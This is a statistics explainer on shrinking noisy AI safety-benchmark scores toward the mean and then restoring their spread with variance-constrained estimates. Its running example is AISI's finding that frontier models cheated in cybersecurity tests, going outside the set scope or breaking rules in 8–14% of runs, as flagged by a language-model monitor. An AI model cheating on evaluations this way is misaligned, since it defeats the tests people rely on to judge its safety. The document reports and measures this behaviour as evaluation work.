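# Shrinking noisy safety scores toward the mean when ranking frontier AI models, and correcting the lost spread

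## Safety scores, sampling noise and the spread between models

A safety benchmark is a set of tasks that measures how often an AI model does something it should not, such as helping with a harmful request or breaking the rules of an exercise. Developers, government institutes and testing firms run these benchmarks on frontier models, the most capable models of their day, and readers compare the results in a table to see which models are safer. But a model can behave differently each time it is given the same task, and evaluators can run only a limited number of attempts, so part of the difference between any two models' scores is chance. Statisticians correct for this with empirical Bayes estimation, which pulls every score toward a common mean. This lowers the average error but leaves the scores closer together than the models' true rates. Variance-constrained estimation then spreads the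 scores back out.

### Why the same model scores differently twice

A run is one attempt by one model at one task. A grader, which may be a program, a person or another AI model, decides whether the run counts as a failure. The failure rate is the share of a model's runs that fail, so a model that fails 12 runs out of 100 has a failure rate of 12%.

Language models produce text in small pieces called tokens. At each step the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random the pick is. At temperature 0 the software always takes the most likely token, but runs can still differ because of rounding in the hardware and the way servers batch requests together. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) measured this variation by running several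 agents (an agent is a model together with the software that lets it use tools) on the same 500 software-repair tasks ten times. Each agent's best and worst scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the agent and its settings, and temperature 0 did not remove the variation. One agent solved 28.8% of the tasks on one pass and 32.4% on another. Two runs at the same task often diverged within the first few percent of their tokens and then led to quite different solutions.

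Refusals of harmful requests vary too. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) gave 876 harmful prompts to four small open models, 20 times each, varying the temperature and the random seed (the starting number for random sampling). For 18 to 28% of the prompts, depending on the model, the grader's label changed at least once between refusal, partial help and full compliance. Between 5 and 12% of the prompts changed label even at temperature 0, though some of those changes came from the grader. Larsen's models had 7 to 12 billion parameters, far fewer than frontier models are thought to have, so the percentages may not apply to frontier models.

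Much of this variation cancels in an average. In five runs of one coding agent described in *AgentLens* (2026), 16 of the 32 test points flipped between pass and fail, but the overall score had a standard deviation of only 0.94 on a scale of 100. *evalci* (2026) points out that the remaining variation can still exceed the reported gap between two models. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) urges evaluators to publish a standard error, which measures this remaining variation, next to each score.

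### True score, observed score and noise variance

A model's true score, θ, is the failure rate it would show over unlimited runs of the test under the same conditions. Its observed score, y, is the failure rate in the runs evaluators actually made. Psychological testers have long made this distinction, and some AI evaluators now make it too. Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026), in *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, treat an agent's score as true ability plus noise. When they repeated 108 professional tasks five times, 18 to 46% of the tasks, depending on the agent, moved between the pass, partial and fail bands.

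"The same conditions" could mean the same questions or new questions of the same kind. NIST's *New Report*, a February 2026 announcement from the US standards agency, distinguishes a model's accuracy on the exact questions in a benchmark from its accuracy on the wider universe of similar questions. Two models can differ significantly on the first measure but not on the second. Here θ means the failure rate on the test as it stands. It does not measure how safe the model is in use. If the grader misses a fifth of all failures, θ will be a fifth too low, and extra runs will not correct the error.

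The noise variance, σ², is the variance of the observed score around the true score. Count a run as 1 if it fails and 0 if it does not. A quantity that equals 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise has variance p(1 − p), and averaging n independent runs divides that variance by n:

σ² = p(1 − p)/n

Nobody knows the true p, so evaluators use the observed score instead. The square root of σ² is the standard error, roughly the typical distance between the observed score and the true one. At a failure rate of 11%, it is 4.4 points with 50 runs, 3.1 points with 100 and 1.4 points with 475. Halving it takes four times as many runs. *Jais 3* (2026) shows the effect of benchmark size in an Arabic-language model that its developers tested three times on every benchmark. The scores had a mean standard deviation of 0.2 points or less on the larger benchmarks, compared with 3.1 points on the least stable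 one. The formula assumes that runs are independent and correctly graded, so repeated attempts at the same tasks or grading mistakes can make the real noise differ from the formula's estimate.

### An example with five models

In July 2026 the AI Security Institute (AISI), a UK government research body, published results on how often frontier models attempt to cheat in its cybersecurity tests. In these tests a model has to find a hidden string of characters inside a simulated computer environment while staying within a set scope and following set rules. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* defines cheating as taking a shortcut to the goal by going outside that scope or breaking those rules. No one had prompted the models to cheat. A language model monitor read and labelled the record of each run. Because the monitor can miss cases, AISI asks readers to treat the rates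 as lower bounds.

AISI published each model's rate in a chart. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the rates in text, with a raw count of 67 runs out of 475 for GPT-5.4. Constantin (2026), *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, gives the same five rates and reports 475 runs for each model. The other four counts below are calculated from the rates, and the standard errors from the formula above.

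| Model | Observed score | Runs with a detected attempt, of 475 | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% | 67 | 1.6 points |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% | 60 | 1.5 points |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% | 54 | 1.5 points |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% | 43 | 1.3 points |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% | 37 | 1.2 points |

The average of the five scores is 11.0%, and at that rate the standard error is about 1.4 points. The standard deviation of the five observed scores is about 2.6 points. (It divides the squared deviations by four and not five, the usual practice when the mean comes from the same data.)

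Neighbouring models in the table are 1.2 to 2.3 points apart. The difference between two scores contains the noise of both, so its standard error is larger, about 2.0 points, and none of the gaps between neighbours can be clearly distinguished from chance. The 6.3-point gap between GPT-5.4 and Claude Mythos Preview is about three standard errors, which is large enough to distinguish clearly from chance.

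AISI's suite has 95 such tasks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. Five attempts at each would make 475 runs, which suggests that tasks were repeated, though this is only an inference from the numbers. The table also covers only one point in time. AISI was already testing newer models by 1 December 2026, when it published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*.

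### Why raw scores exaggerate the differences

The true spread, A, is the variance of the true scores across models. It measures how much the models really differ, and evaluators never see it directly, because what they have is the variance of the observed scores. An observed score is the true score plus an error, y = θ + e. The error averages zero whatever the model's true score, so it is uncorrelated with θ and the two variances simply add:

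variance of observed scores = A + σ²

Since σ² depends a little on each model's failure rate, this sum uses its average over the models. The equation holds on average over many tests, but the observed variance in a single table of five models can be noticeably higher or lower than the sum.

Suppose all five models had the same true score of 11%, so that the true spread was zero. With 475 runs each, the observed scores would still have a standard deviation of about 1.4 points, and the highest and lowest would typically be about 3.3 points apart. A reader who took these scores at face value would wrongly conclude that one model was the safest and another the least safe.

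In the AISI data, the observed variance is 6.55 squared points and the average noise variance is 2.05. Subtracting the noise leaves an estimated true variance of 4.50, which is a standard deviation between models of about 2.1 points, compared with 2.6 for the raw scores. The raw scores therefore exaggerate the spread by about a fifth, though this figure is rough because it comes from only five models. The exaggeration is much larger with fewer runs. If AISI had made 100 runs per model, the noise variance would have been about 9.7, and raw scores for the same five models would have had a standard deviation of around 3.8 points, nearly double the 2.1.

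A model at the top of a table usually has both a high true score and good luck, and a model at the bottom has usually had bad luck. The true scores stay the same on a second test, but the luck does not carry over, so on average the extreme scores move toward the middle. Statisticians call this regression to the mean.

In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) measured regression toward the mean on public leaderboards for AI models. They randomly split each benchmark's tasks into two halves, ranked the models on one half, checked the same models' scores on the other, and repeated this 200 times. In each of the 14 benchmarks, the first-placed model scored lower, on average, on the other half, and the mean drop across the benchmarks was 2.38 points. On SWE-bench Verified, a software benchmark with 173 entries, the leader lost 1.96 points. The movement in both directions is easiest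 to see on an airline customer-service benchmark with only seven models and 50 tasks, where the leader lost 4.4 points, the fourth-placed model's score did not change and the fifth gained 2.0. On the retail version of the same benchmark, the leader lost 4.6 points, while the fourth and fifth gained 1.7 and 1.1.

Xu and colleagues estimate that the effect on a full leaderboard is roughly 1/√2, or 70%, of these figures, because half a benchmark is noisier than a whole one. They also simulated a leaderboard with known true scores, modelled on SWE-bench Verified at nearly its full size, and the winner's observed score exceeded its true score by 1.41 points on average. All of these benchmarks measure capability, where a high score is good. The same arithmetic applies to failure rates, where a high score is bad, so the model that looks least safe tends to look a little worse than it is, and the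 one that looks safest tends to look a little better.

If the true scores follow a bell curve, a retest should on average move each score toward the mean by a fraction of its distance equal to the share of observed variance that is noise. In the AISI data that share is 2.05/6.55, or about 31%. On a second set of 475 runs, GPT-5.4 should therefore score about one point lower than 14.1% and Claude Mythos Preview about one point higher than 7.8%, even if neither model has changed. Empirical Bayes shrinkage makes this correction without a retest by pulling the scores toward a common value.

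Regression to the mean can mislead people who act on a bad score. A developer that takes its worst-scoring model, adjusts its training and tests it again will probably see a better score even if the adjustment did nothing. To find out how much of the improvement came from the adjustment, the developer would need to compare the model with others that scored as badly and were not adjusted.

### Three questions to put to a table

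People use a table of safety scores for different purposes. A company that has already decided to use GPT-5.4 wants to know how unsafe that model is, so it needs an estimate as close as possible to the model's true score. The other four models matter only to the extent that their scores improve that estimate.

A buyer choosing a model wants to know how the models rank. The size of the gaps between scores doesn't matter for this, because doubling every gap would leave the ranking unchanged.

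Others ask how much the models differ as a group. A regulator may want to know how many models on the market exceed some limit, or whether the choice of model makes enough difference to be worth regulating. AISI found no clear link between a model's capability and its rate of attempted cheating, and suggested that the details of how developers train a model substantially shape the behaviour. There is more for training methods to explain if the true spread between models is larger, but raw scores overstate that spread.

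The same set of scores may not be best for estimating one model's true score, ranking the models and describing how the true scores are distributed. This point comes from general statistics rather than work on AI. In *Triple-goal estimates in two-stage hierarchical models*, Shen and Louis (1998) considered the posterior mean, which is the average of a true score's probability distribution given the data. Posterior means have the smallest expected squared error, so they are the natural choice for a company interested in one model. Shen and Louis noted that they can perform poorly for ranking and for describing the distribution of true scores.

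Suppose five models with different true scores take a test so short that noise swamps the differences between them. The best estimate for each model is then very close to the overall average, say 11%, because its own few runs carry almost no information. These five near-identical estimates minimize expected squared error, but anyone who read them as a description of the group would wrongly conclude that the models hardly differ.

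Paddock, Ridgeway and colleagues (2006), in *Flexible Distributions for Triple-Goal Estimates in Two-Stage Hierarchical Models*, accept that no single estimate can be optimal for all three goals. They still favour reporting one set of numbers that does well on each, because they think this makes results easier to communicate and more credible. That concern is reasonable for a safety table, since a reader who finds three different scores for the same model may well trust none of them.

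## How empirical Bayes pulls scores together

A company that has chosen GPT-5.4 has two pieces of evidence about the model's true score. GPT-5.4 itself scored 14.1% over 475 runs, and the five models as a group averaged 11%, with none very far from that average. Because of regression to the mean, the best guess for GPT-5.4's true score lies between 11% and 14.1%, and empirical Bayes calculates where in that range it falls.

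### The posterior mean

Suppose the true scores of models follow a bell curve, or normal distribution, with mean μ and variance A. This is the prior distribution, and it describes what an evaluator could expect of a model before testing it. Suppose also that a model's observed score y follows a normal distribution around its true score θ, with noise variance σ². Bayes' rule multiplies the two curves together to give the posterior distribution, which shows how likely each value of θ is given the observed score:

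p(θ | y) ∝ exp(−(y − θ)²/2σ²) × exp(−(θ − μ)²/2A)

The first factor is large when θ is close to the observed score, and the second is large when θ is close to the mean. Their product is another bell curve, so its peak is also its mean. At the peak the derivative of the exponent is zero:

(y − θ)/σ² = (θ − μ)/A

Solving for θ gives the posterior mean:

posterior mean = μ + λ(y − μ), where λ = A/(A + σ²)

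λ is the reliability, the share of the observed variance that reflects real differences between models. If λ is 0.69, the posterior mean keeps 69% of a model's distance from the average. With unlimited runs, σ² would be 0, λ would be 1 and the posterior mean would equal the observed score. If the models did not differ, λ would be 0 and every model's posterior mean would be the average.

The posterior mean has the smallest expected squared error of any estimate. Given the observed score, the expected squared error of a guess d is the posterior variance plus the squared distance between d and the posterior mean, and that distance is zero only when d is the posterior mean. The posterior variance is λσ², so shrinkage cuts the average squared error from σ² to λσ².

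The formula is useful even when the true scores do not follow a bell curve. The best-fitting straight line for predicting the true score θ from the observed score y has slope λ, because the covariance of θ and y is A and the variance of y is A + σ². So μ + λ(y − μ) is the best straight-line correction whatever the shape of the prior, though a curved correction can do better if the prior is far from a bell curve.

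*Don't Pass@k* (2025) proposes scoring language models by their posterior means when an evaluation has few trials, because posterior means minimize squared error. Its prior is either uniform, which treats every success rate as equally likely, or based on earlier evidence about the model, so one model's score does not depend on how the others did. The prior matters a great deal when runs are few. With five runs per task and a uniform prior, a model that never failed would still get an estimated failure rate of 1/7, or 14%, on every task. Empirical Bayes instead estimates the prior from the scores of all the models.

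### The same formula for counts

Failure counts are whole numbers and failure rates cannot go below zero, so a bell curve is only an approximation. The beta-binomial model fits counts more closely. It assumes that the number of failures x in n runs follows a binomial distribution, the distribution of heads in n tosses of a biased coin, and that the models' true scores follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. A beta distribution has two parameters, a and b, and its mean is a/(a + b). After x failures in n runs, the posterior is another beta distribution with mean

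(a + x)/(a + b + n)

The posterior mean is the failure rate the model would have had if evaluators had added a + b imaginary runs to its record, a of them failures. With m = a + b and prior mean μ, it is again μ + λ(y − μ), now with λ = n/(n + m). *Rgbp* (2016), a package for the statistical language R, offers this model alongside the normal one and notes that both have posterior means of this straight-line form.

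The two versions of λ agree. A beta distribution has variance A = μ(1 − μ)/(m + 1), and the noise variance of n runs, averaged over the prior, is σ² = A × m/n. Substituting these into A/(A + σ²) gives n/(n + m). For the AISI cheating data, the mean is 11% and the true variance is 4.5 squared points, so m is about 217. Shrinking GPT-5.4's score is therefore like adding 217 runs, 24 of them failures, to its 475.

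Adding imaginary runs also helps with models that never fail. The usual formula p(1 − p)/n gives a noise variance of zero for a model with no failures, as if its true score were certain to be 0%. With 24 imaginary failures among 217 imaginary runs, a model with no failures in 475 runs would have an estimated failure rate of 3.4%.

Estimates for models with fewer runs move further toward the mean. A model with 50 runs on the same test would have a reliability of 50/267, or 0.19, so its estimate would keep less than a fifth of its distance from the mean. *Empirical Bayes estimation of proportions with application to cowbird parasitism rates* (1996) applies the same rule in ecology, moving each estimated rate toward the overall mean by an amount that depends on its precision.

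### Estimating the mean and the spread from the scores

In practice nobody knows μ or A. The usual estimate of μ is the average of the observed scores. For A, Morris (1983), in *Parametric Empirical Bayes Inference*, subtracts the noise variance from the variance of the observed scores, as in the earlier calculation for the AISI data, and replaces any negative result with zero:

estimated A = max(0, observed variance − σ²)

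The cut-off is necessary because the scores can, by chance, vary less than noise alone would usually make them, which would give a negative variance estimate. When the cut-off applies, λ is zero and every model gets the same estimate. Equal estimates describe the models poorly, because a short test can produce them even when the models differ.

For the AISI data, A is about 4.5 squared points out of an observed variance of 6.55, so λ is 0.69. For GPT-5.4, the posterior mean is 11 + 0.69 × 3.1, or 13.1%.

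| Model | Observed score | Posterior mean | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% | 13.1% | −1.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% | 12.1% | −0.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% | 11.3% | −0.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% | 9.7% | +0.6 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% | 8.8% | +1.0 |

The gap between the highest and lowest scores falls from 6.3 points to 4.3. The order stays the same because every model had 475 runs and the calculation uses one λ for all of them.

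### Why pooling lowers the total error

Empirical Bayes lets Claude Opus 4.7's runs affect the estimate for GPT-5.4 because it assumes that both models are random draws from one population. James and Stein proved in *Estimation with Quadratic Loss* (1961) that shrinkage lowers the total error even without this assumption, which a reader may doubt when the models are five products from two companies.

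Consider k models with fixed true scores, and suppose an evaluator multiplies every score's distance from some chosen value μ by a factor c. The expected total squared error is then

kc²σ² + (1 − c)² × (sum of the squared distances of the true scores from μ)

The first term is noise and the second is the bias that shrinking introduces. With c = 1 there is no shrinking, and the total is kσ². Lowering c to 0.99 reduces the noise term by about 2% but raises the bias term from zero to only one ten-thousandth of the summed squared distances. A small enough amount of shrinking therefore lowers the total for any set of true scores.

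The hard part is choosing c, because the best value depends on how far the true scores lie from μ. The observed scores contain evidence about this. If they are widely scattered relative to the noise, the true scores must be scattered too, and c should be close to 1. James and Stein found a rule for setting c from the scores that has a lower expected total error than the raw scores for every possible set of true scores, provided there are at least three. No rule can do this for one or two. The version that pulls toward the average of the scores, ȳ, needs at least four:

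estimate = ȳ + (1 − (k − 3)σ²/S) × (y − ȳ)

Here S is the sum of the squared distances of the observed scores from their average. The proof assumes that the errors are independent and normal, with the same known variance for every model.

The gain is largest when the true scores lie close together. If the noise variance is 1 and ten true values all equal the chosen point, James and Stein's rule has an expected total error of 2, against 10 for the raw scores. The advantage shrinks toward zero as the true values move away from that point. *Empirical Bayes and the James–Stein Estimator*, a textbook chapter by Bradley Efron, covers an intermediate case, in which the variance of the true values equals the noise variance. With ten cases, an evaluator who knew the prior would have an expected total error of 5, and one who had to estimate the spread from the scores would have 6.

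Estimating the prior adds less error when there are more cases. *Bayes, Oracle Bayes and Empirical Bayes* (Efron, 2019) reports a simulation with 1,500 true values in two separate clusters. The average squared error was 1.0 for the raw observations, 0.563 for an ideal correction based on the true distribution, and 0.571 for a correction that estimated the distribution from the observations. With 150 values, the error of the estimated correction would be about 0.64.

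The AISI data have only five models and an S of about 26.2, so James and Stein's formula removes 2 × 2.05/26.2, or 16%, of each model's distance from the average. That is about half of the 31% in the table above. Morris explains that the share of the variance that is noise, σ²/(A + σ²), is a curved function of A, so putting an estimate of A into it gives too much shrinkage on average. Multiplying the estimated share by (k − 3)/(k − 1) corrects for this. The factor is 0.5 for five models and 0.98 for a hundred. With the correction, the estimates for the five models range from 13.6% down to 8.3%. Neither set of estimates is precise, because A is very uncertain with so few models.

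The expected benefit is also modest. If A and μ were known exactly, shrinkage would cut the average squared error by 31%. When both are estimated from five scores, the cut is about 13% by Morris's error formula. A developer could get a similar gain in accuracy by running each model about 70 more times.

### A test on baseball players

The best-known practical test is in Efron and Morris (1975), *Data Analysis Using Stein's Estimator and its Generalizations*. They used the batting averages of 18 major league baseball players after each player's first 45 at-bats of the 1970 season to predict how each would do over the rest of the season. A batting average is the share of at-bats that end in a hit, so after 45 at-bats it is statistically similar to a failure rate over 45 runs. They checked the predictions against the rest of the season, which averaged about 370 at-bats per player.

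Efron and Morris wanted every player to have the same noise variance, so they used players whom the *New York Times* had listed with exactly 45 at-bats. They included Roberto Clemente, whom they knew to be an unusually good hitter, because an extreme case should be hard for a method that pulls everyone toward the middle. Before shrinking the averages, they transformed them to a scale on which the noise variance was close to 1 for all players.

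The estimated reliability was 0.21, so the method removed nearly four fifths of each player's distance from the average. The total squared error was 17.56 for the raw averages and 5.01 for the shrunken ones, a 3.5-fold reduction. The shrunken estimate was more accurate than the raw average for 15 of the 18 players. Clemente was one of the three exceptions. He hit .400 in his first 45 at-bats, the method predicted .290, and he went on to hit .346.

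The statistician John Tukey had said in 1972 that shrinkage would not reduce error by more than ten percent in practical problems, but on this data it reduced error by over 70%. This is one small data set, but Efron and Morris reported that their three examples were the only ones they had considered for the paper, so they had not picked them from a larger set. Morris later listed applications with more at stake, including Census Bureau income estimates for small areas and false-alarm rates at New York fire alarm boxes. In each, shrinkage predicted new data better than the traditional method.

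None of these tests involved AI models. The baseball data had much lower reliability than the AISI data, so it had more noise to remove. The closest comparison in AI would be a short test of many models, with perhaps 50 runs each.

### When one model really is different

James and Stein's theorem applies only to the total error, so shrinkage can still increase the error for a single model. Efron's textbook chapter shows this in a simulation with ten true values and a noise variance of 1. Nine of the values lay between −0.81 and 1.89, and the tenth was an outlier at 4. Over 1,000 repetitions, shrinking toward zero lowered the average total squared error from 10.12 to 8.13. It improved the estimates of all nine values but raised the average squared error for the outlier from 1.08 to 2.04.

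Shrinkage pulls outliers toward the mean, which is a serious drawback in safety testing because the outlier may be the model people most need to know about. If four models have a true cheating rate of 10% and a fifth has a true rate of 20%, shrinkage will on average make the fifth look better than it is.

Efron and Morris describe one remedy, which is to use James and Stein's estimate but limit how far it can move from the raw score. With a limit of one standard error, the chapter's prediction for Clemente would be .334 instead of .294, and the method would lose only about 10% of its overall advantage. In the AISI data the largest pull is 1.0 point, less than one standard error, so this limit would not change any of the estimates.

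Another remedy is to stop assuming that the true scores follow a bell curve. Efron (2023), in *Machine learning and the James–Stein estimator*, reanalysed a study that compared 6,033 genes in cancer patients and healthy people. Most genes showed little or no difference, and a few seemed to show a large one. For a gene measured at 4 standard errors from zero, the straight-line formula gave an estimate of 0.90, while a curved formula fitted to the data gave 2.56. The distribution's shape is visible because there are thousands of genes. Most safety tables have fewer than 20 models, and Efron notes that there would be little hope of seeing such detail with 20 cases or fewer.

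### Why the shrunken scores lie too close together

Even when the prior is exactly right and every posterior mean is the best available estimate, the posterior means as a group vary less than the true scores do. To see why, write each true score as

θ = posterior mean + remainder

The remainder is the part of the true score that the test did not reveal. For any observed score it averages zero, because the posterior mean is by definition the average of θ given that score. It is therefore uncorrelated with the posterior mean, and the two variances add. Statisticians call this the law of total variance:

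variance of true scores = variance of posterior means + average posterior variance

The last term is positive whenever the test leaves any uncertainty, so the posterior means must have a smaller variance than the true scores. Nothing in this argument requires a bell curve. In the normal model the posterior variance is λσ², which gives

variance of posterior means = A − λσ² = λA

A direct calculation gives the same result. Shrinking multiplies every score's distance from the mean by λ, so it multiplies the variance of the scores by λ². The variance of the observed scores is A + σ², which equals A/λ, so the variance of the shrunken scores is λ² × A/λ = λA.

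For the AISI data, the estimated true variance is 4.5. About 3.1 of that is variance among the posterior means, and about 1.4 is the remaining uncertainty about each model. A table that shows only the posterior means leaves out the 1.4.

The standard deviation of the posterior means is √λ times the true one, while that of the raw scores is too large, at 1/√λ times the true one. The table below shows how many runs per model would give each reliability, assuming a true standard deviation of 2.1 points, as in the AISI example.

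| Reliability (λ) | Runs per model | Standard deviation of raw scores | Standard deviation of posterior means | Posterior means relative to true (√λ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | about 1,950 | 2.2 points | 2.0 points | 95% |
| 0.5 | about 217 | 3.0 points | 1.5 points | 71% |
| 0.2 | about 54 | 4.7 points | 0.9 points | 45% |

At a reliability of 0.9, the compression hardly matters. At 0.2, the posterior means have less than half the true spread, while the raw scores have more than twice the true spread. The AISI data fall in between, with a reliability of 0.69. Their posterior means have a standard deviation of about 1.8 points, which is 83% of the estimated true standard deviation.

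### Eddington's warning and a marketing example

Astronomers met the same problem with parallax, the small apparent shift in a star's position that reveals its distance. In the 1920s Arthur Eddington devised a correction for noisy parallax measurements, and in 1940 he complained that colleagues were using it "in an illegitimate way". They corrected each star's measurement and then treated the distribution of the corrected values as a better estimate of the true distribution. Eddington called this fallacious, because the spread of the corrected values is too narrow by as much as the spread of the raw values is too wide. In the normal model the two errors are exactly equal as ratios, since the corrected values have the true standard deviation multiplied by √λ and the raw values have it divided by √λ.

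Jaffe, Ignatiadis and Sen tell this story in *Constrained Denoising, Empirical Bayes, and Optimal Transport* (2026) and note that astronomers still often make the mistake Eddington described. They also give a modern example from marketing, in which an online shop e-mailed some customers about women's merchandise, sent others nothing, and recorded who visited its website. The researchers divided the 64,000 recent customers in the data into segments by such things as past spending, type of neighbourhood and time since the last purchase, and kept the 543 segments with enough customers and visits.

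For each segment, they estimated the log-odds ratio, which is positive if the e-mail made a visit more likely and negative if it made a visit less likely. The raw estimates were too widely spread. After empirical Bayes shrinkage, almost every estimate was positive, and a manager looking at a chart of them could have concluded that the e-mail worked on practically everyone.

Jaffe and colleagues then estimated the distribution of the true effects directly (deconvolution). The result indicated two groups of segments, one in which the e-mail clearly increased visits and another in which the effects centred on zero, with some positive and some negative. Shrinkage had made the negative effects look positive by pulling them toward the positive overall mean. Negative values reappeared when the researchers stretched the estimates to the right variance.

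Nobody knows the true effect in any of these segments, so the evidence for negative effects depends on the deconvolution being roughly right, but the variance argument does not depend on it. Estimates pulled together in this way could not show how many segments lay below zero, even if each estimate was accurate individually.

### What happens to the worst model in a safety table

In a safety table, compression makes the worst model look closer to average than the worst true score is likely to be. GPT-5.4 has the highest posterior mean of the five models, 13.1%, but GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5 may have a higher true score. Whenever one of them does, the worst true score is above GPT-5.4's. The expected value of the worst true score is therefore always higher than the highest posterior mean, and is about 13.5% with μ and A fixed at their estimates. The expected value of the best true score is about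 8.5%, which is lower than the lowest posterior mean, 8.8%.

These differences are small because AISI made 475 runs per model and the table has only five models. They matter more to a regulator who wants to know how many models exceed a limit. If the true scores of 100 models followed a bell curve with a mean of 11% and a standard deviation of 2.1 points, about three true scores would exceed a limit of 15%. With 475 runs per model, about six raw scores would exceed it, but only about one posterior mean would. With 54 runs per model, almost no posterior means would, and a regulator who counted them would probably conclude that every model complied.

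## Estimates constrained to have the right variance

A regulator counting the models above a high limit will find too few using posterior means and too many using raw scores. *Estimating a Population of Parameter Values Using Bayes and Empirical Bayes Methods* (Thomas Louis, 1984) proposed a compromise that shrinks every score toward the mean, but only until the estimates vary as much as the true scores do. *Constrained Bayes Estimation with Applications* (Malay Ghosh, 1992) generalized the method. Statisticians call the results constrained Bayes estimates or variance-constrained estimates.

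### The problem Louis and Ghosh solved

The posterior mean has the least expected squared error of any estimate. Louis kept that aim but added two conditions: the estimates must have the same mean as the true scores and the same variance. If d is a rule that turns an observed score y into an estimate, the problem is

minimize E[(d − θ)²] subject to E[d] = μ and Var[d] = A

Here E stands for the average, and Var for the variance, over all the models that the prior describes.

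A rule could satisfy both conditions and still rank the models backwards, giving the safest model the highest failure rate. Minimizing the squared error excludes such rules because it keeps the estimates as close as possible to the true scores of their respective models.

Louis solved the problem for scores and priors that follow normal distributions, and Ghosh extended the solution to other distributions. *Bayesian Decision-theoretic Methods for Parameter Ensembles with Application to Epidemiology* (2011), a thesis on comparing disease rates between areas, describes both results.

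### Why the solution is a stretch

Write θ̂ for the posterior mean. The expected squared error of any rule d splits into two parts:

E[(d − θ)²] = E[(θ̂ − θ)²] + E[(d − θ̂)²]

There is no cross term because, given the observed score, the true score has mean θ̂. The first part is the error of the posterior mean, which no rule can reduce. Louis's problem is therefore to find the estimates closest to the posterior means among those with variance A. *Dominance properties of constrained Bayes and empirical Bayes estimators* (Kubokawa and Strawderman, 2013) uses the same split for a related problem, in which estimates for small areas have to agree with an average for the whole region.

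The posterior means have variance λA, and the new estimates must have variance A. If r is the correlation between the two, then

E[(d − θ̂)²] = A + λA − 2rA√λ

Only r is open to choice, and the distance is smallest when r is 1. A correlation of 1 means that d is a rising straight-line function of θ̂. Only one such line gives the right mean and variance. It multiplies each posterior mean's distance from μ by the ratio of the two standard deviations, √A/√(λA), which is 1/√λ:

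constrained estimate = μ + (θ̂ − μ)/√λ

Since θ̂ − μ equals λ(y − μ), this is the same as

constrained estimate = μ + √λ(y − μ)

A posterior mean keeps a fraction λ of the raw score's distance from the mean, and a constrained estimate keeps √λ. At a reliability of 0.5, for example, the posterior mean keeps 50% of the distance and the constrained estimate keeps 71%. The spread of the constrained estimates is the geometric mean of the two wrong spreads that Eddington described.

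The argument depends on a bell curve only for the variance λA of the posterior means. With any other prior, the stretch factor is the standard deviation of the true scores divided by that of the posterior means. Jaffe and colleagues also give the square-root formula for a family of models in which the posterior mean is a linear function of the score. This family includes the beta-binomial model for failure counts, so the formula also applies to counts. An AI model with no failures in 475 runs and a posterior mean of 3.4% would have a constrained estimate of 1.9%.

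### The five models again

For the AISI cheating data, λ is 0.69 and √λ is 0.83. GPT-5.4 scored 3.1 points above the average of 11%, so its constrained estimate is 11 + 0.83 × 3.1, or 13.6%.

| Model | Observed score | Posterior mean | Constrained estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% | 13.1% | 13.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% | 12.1% | 12.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% | 11.3% | 11.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% | 9.7% | 9.4% |
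| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% | 8.8% | 8.3% |

The gap between the highest and lowest scores is 6.3 points for the raw scores, 4.3 for the posterior means and 5.2 for the constrained estimates. The constrained estimates have a standard deviation of 2.1 points, which is the estimated standard deviation of the true scores. The order of the models again stays the same.

Morris's small-sample correction to the posterior means also gave a range from 13.6% down to 8.3%. The match with Louis's range is a coincidence, because Morris's correction nearly vanishes with a hundred models, while Louis's stretch does not depend on the number of models.

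### What the stretch costs in accuracy

Stretching moves the estimates away from the posterior means, so it must increase the expected squared error. Putting r = 1 into the formula for the distance gives an extra error of A(1 − √λ)². Suppose that every model has the same noise variance and that μ and A are known. Then the expected squared errors are:

raw score: σ²

posterior mean: A(1 − λ)

constrained estimate: A(1 − λ) + A(1 − √λ)² = 2A(1 − √λ)

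Dividing the last error by the one before it shows that the constraint multiplies the error by 2/(1 + √λ). The table below gives the errors in squared percentage points for a true variance of 4.5, as in the AISI example.

| Reliability (λ) | Runs per model | Raw score | Posterior mean | Constrained estimate | Cost factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | about 1,950 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.46 | 1.03 |
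| 0.69 | 475 | 2.05 | 1.41 | 1.54 | 1.09 |
| 0.5 | about 217 | 4.50 | 2.25 | 2.64 | 1.17 |
| 0.2 | about 54 | 18.00 | 3.60 | 4.98 | 1.38 |

With 475 runs per model, the posterior means have 31% less squared error than the raw scores, and the constrained estimates have 25% less. AISI could make up the difference by running each model about 60 more times. These figures are somewhat optimistic for a real table of five models, because evaluators have to estimate A from the scores.

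The constraint adds more error when tests are short. If an evaluator ignored the test and gave every model the average score, the expected squared error would be A, or 4.5 in this example. At a reliability of 0.2, the constrained estimates have a larger error, 4.98. The two errors are equal at a reliability of 0.25, or about 72 runs per model here. Below that, the constrained estimates still have the right spread, but a reader interested in one model would do better with the overall average.

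### Two limits on the cost

Jaffe and colleagues prove two general limits on the error of constrained estimates. Neither requires the true scores to follow a bell curve.

The error is at most twice the Bayes risk, which is the expected squared error of the posterior mean. To prove this for a single benchmark, let s be the standard deviation of the true scores and b that of the posterior means. By the law of total variance, the Bayes risk is s² − b² = (s − b)(s + b). Stretching adds an error of (s − b)², which is the Bayes risk multiplied by (s − b)/(s + b). This fraction is at most 1, and it is close to 1 only when b is close to zero, which happens when the test provides almost no information about the models.

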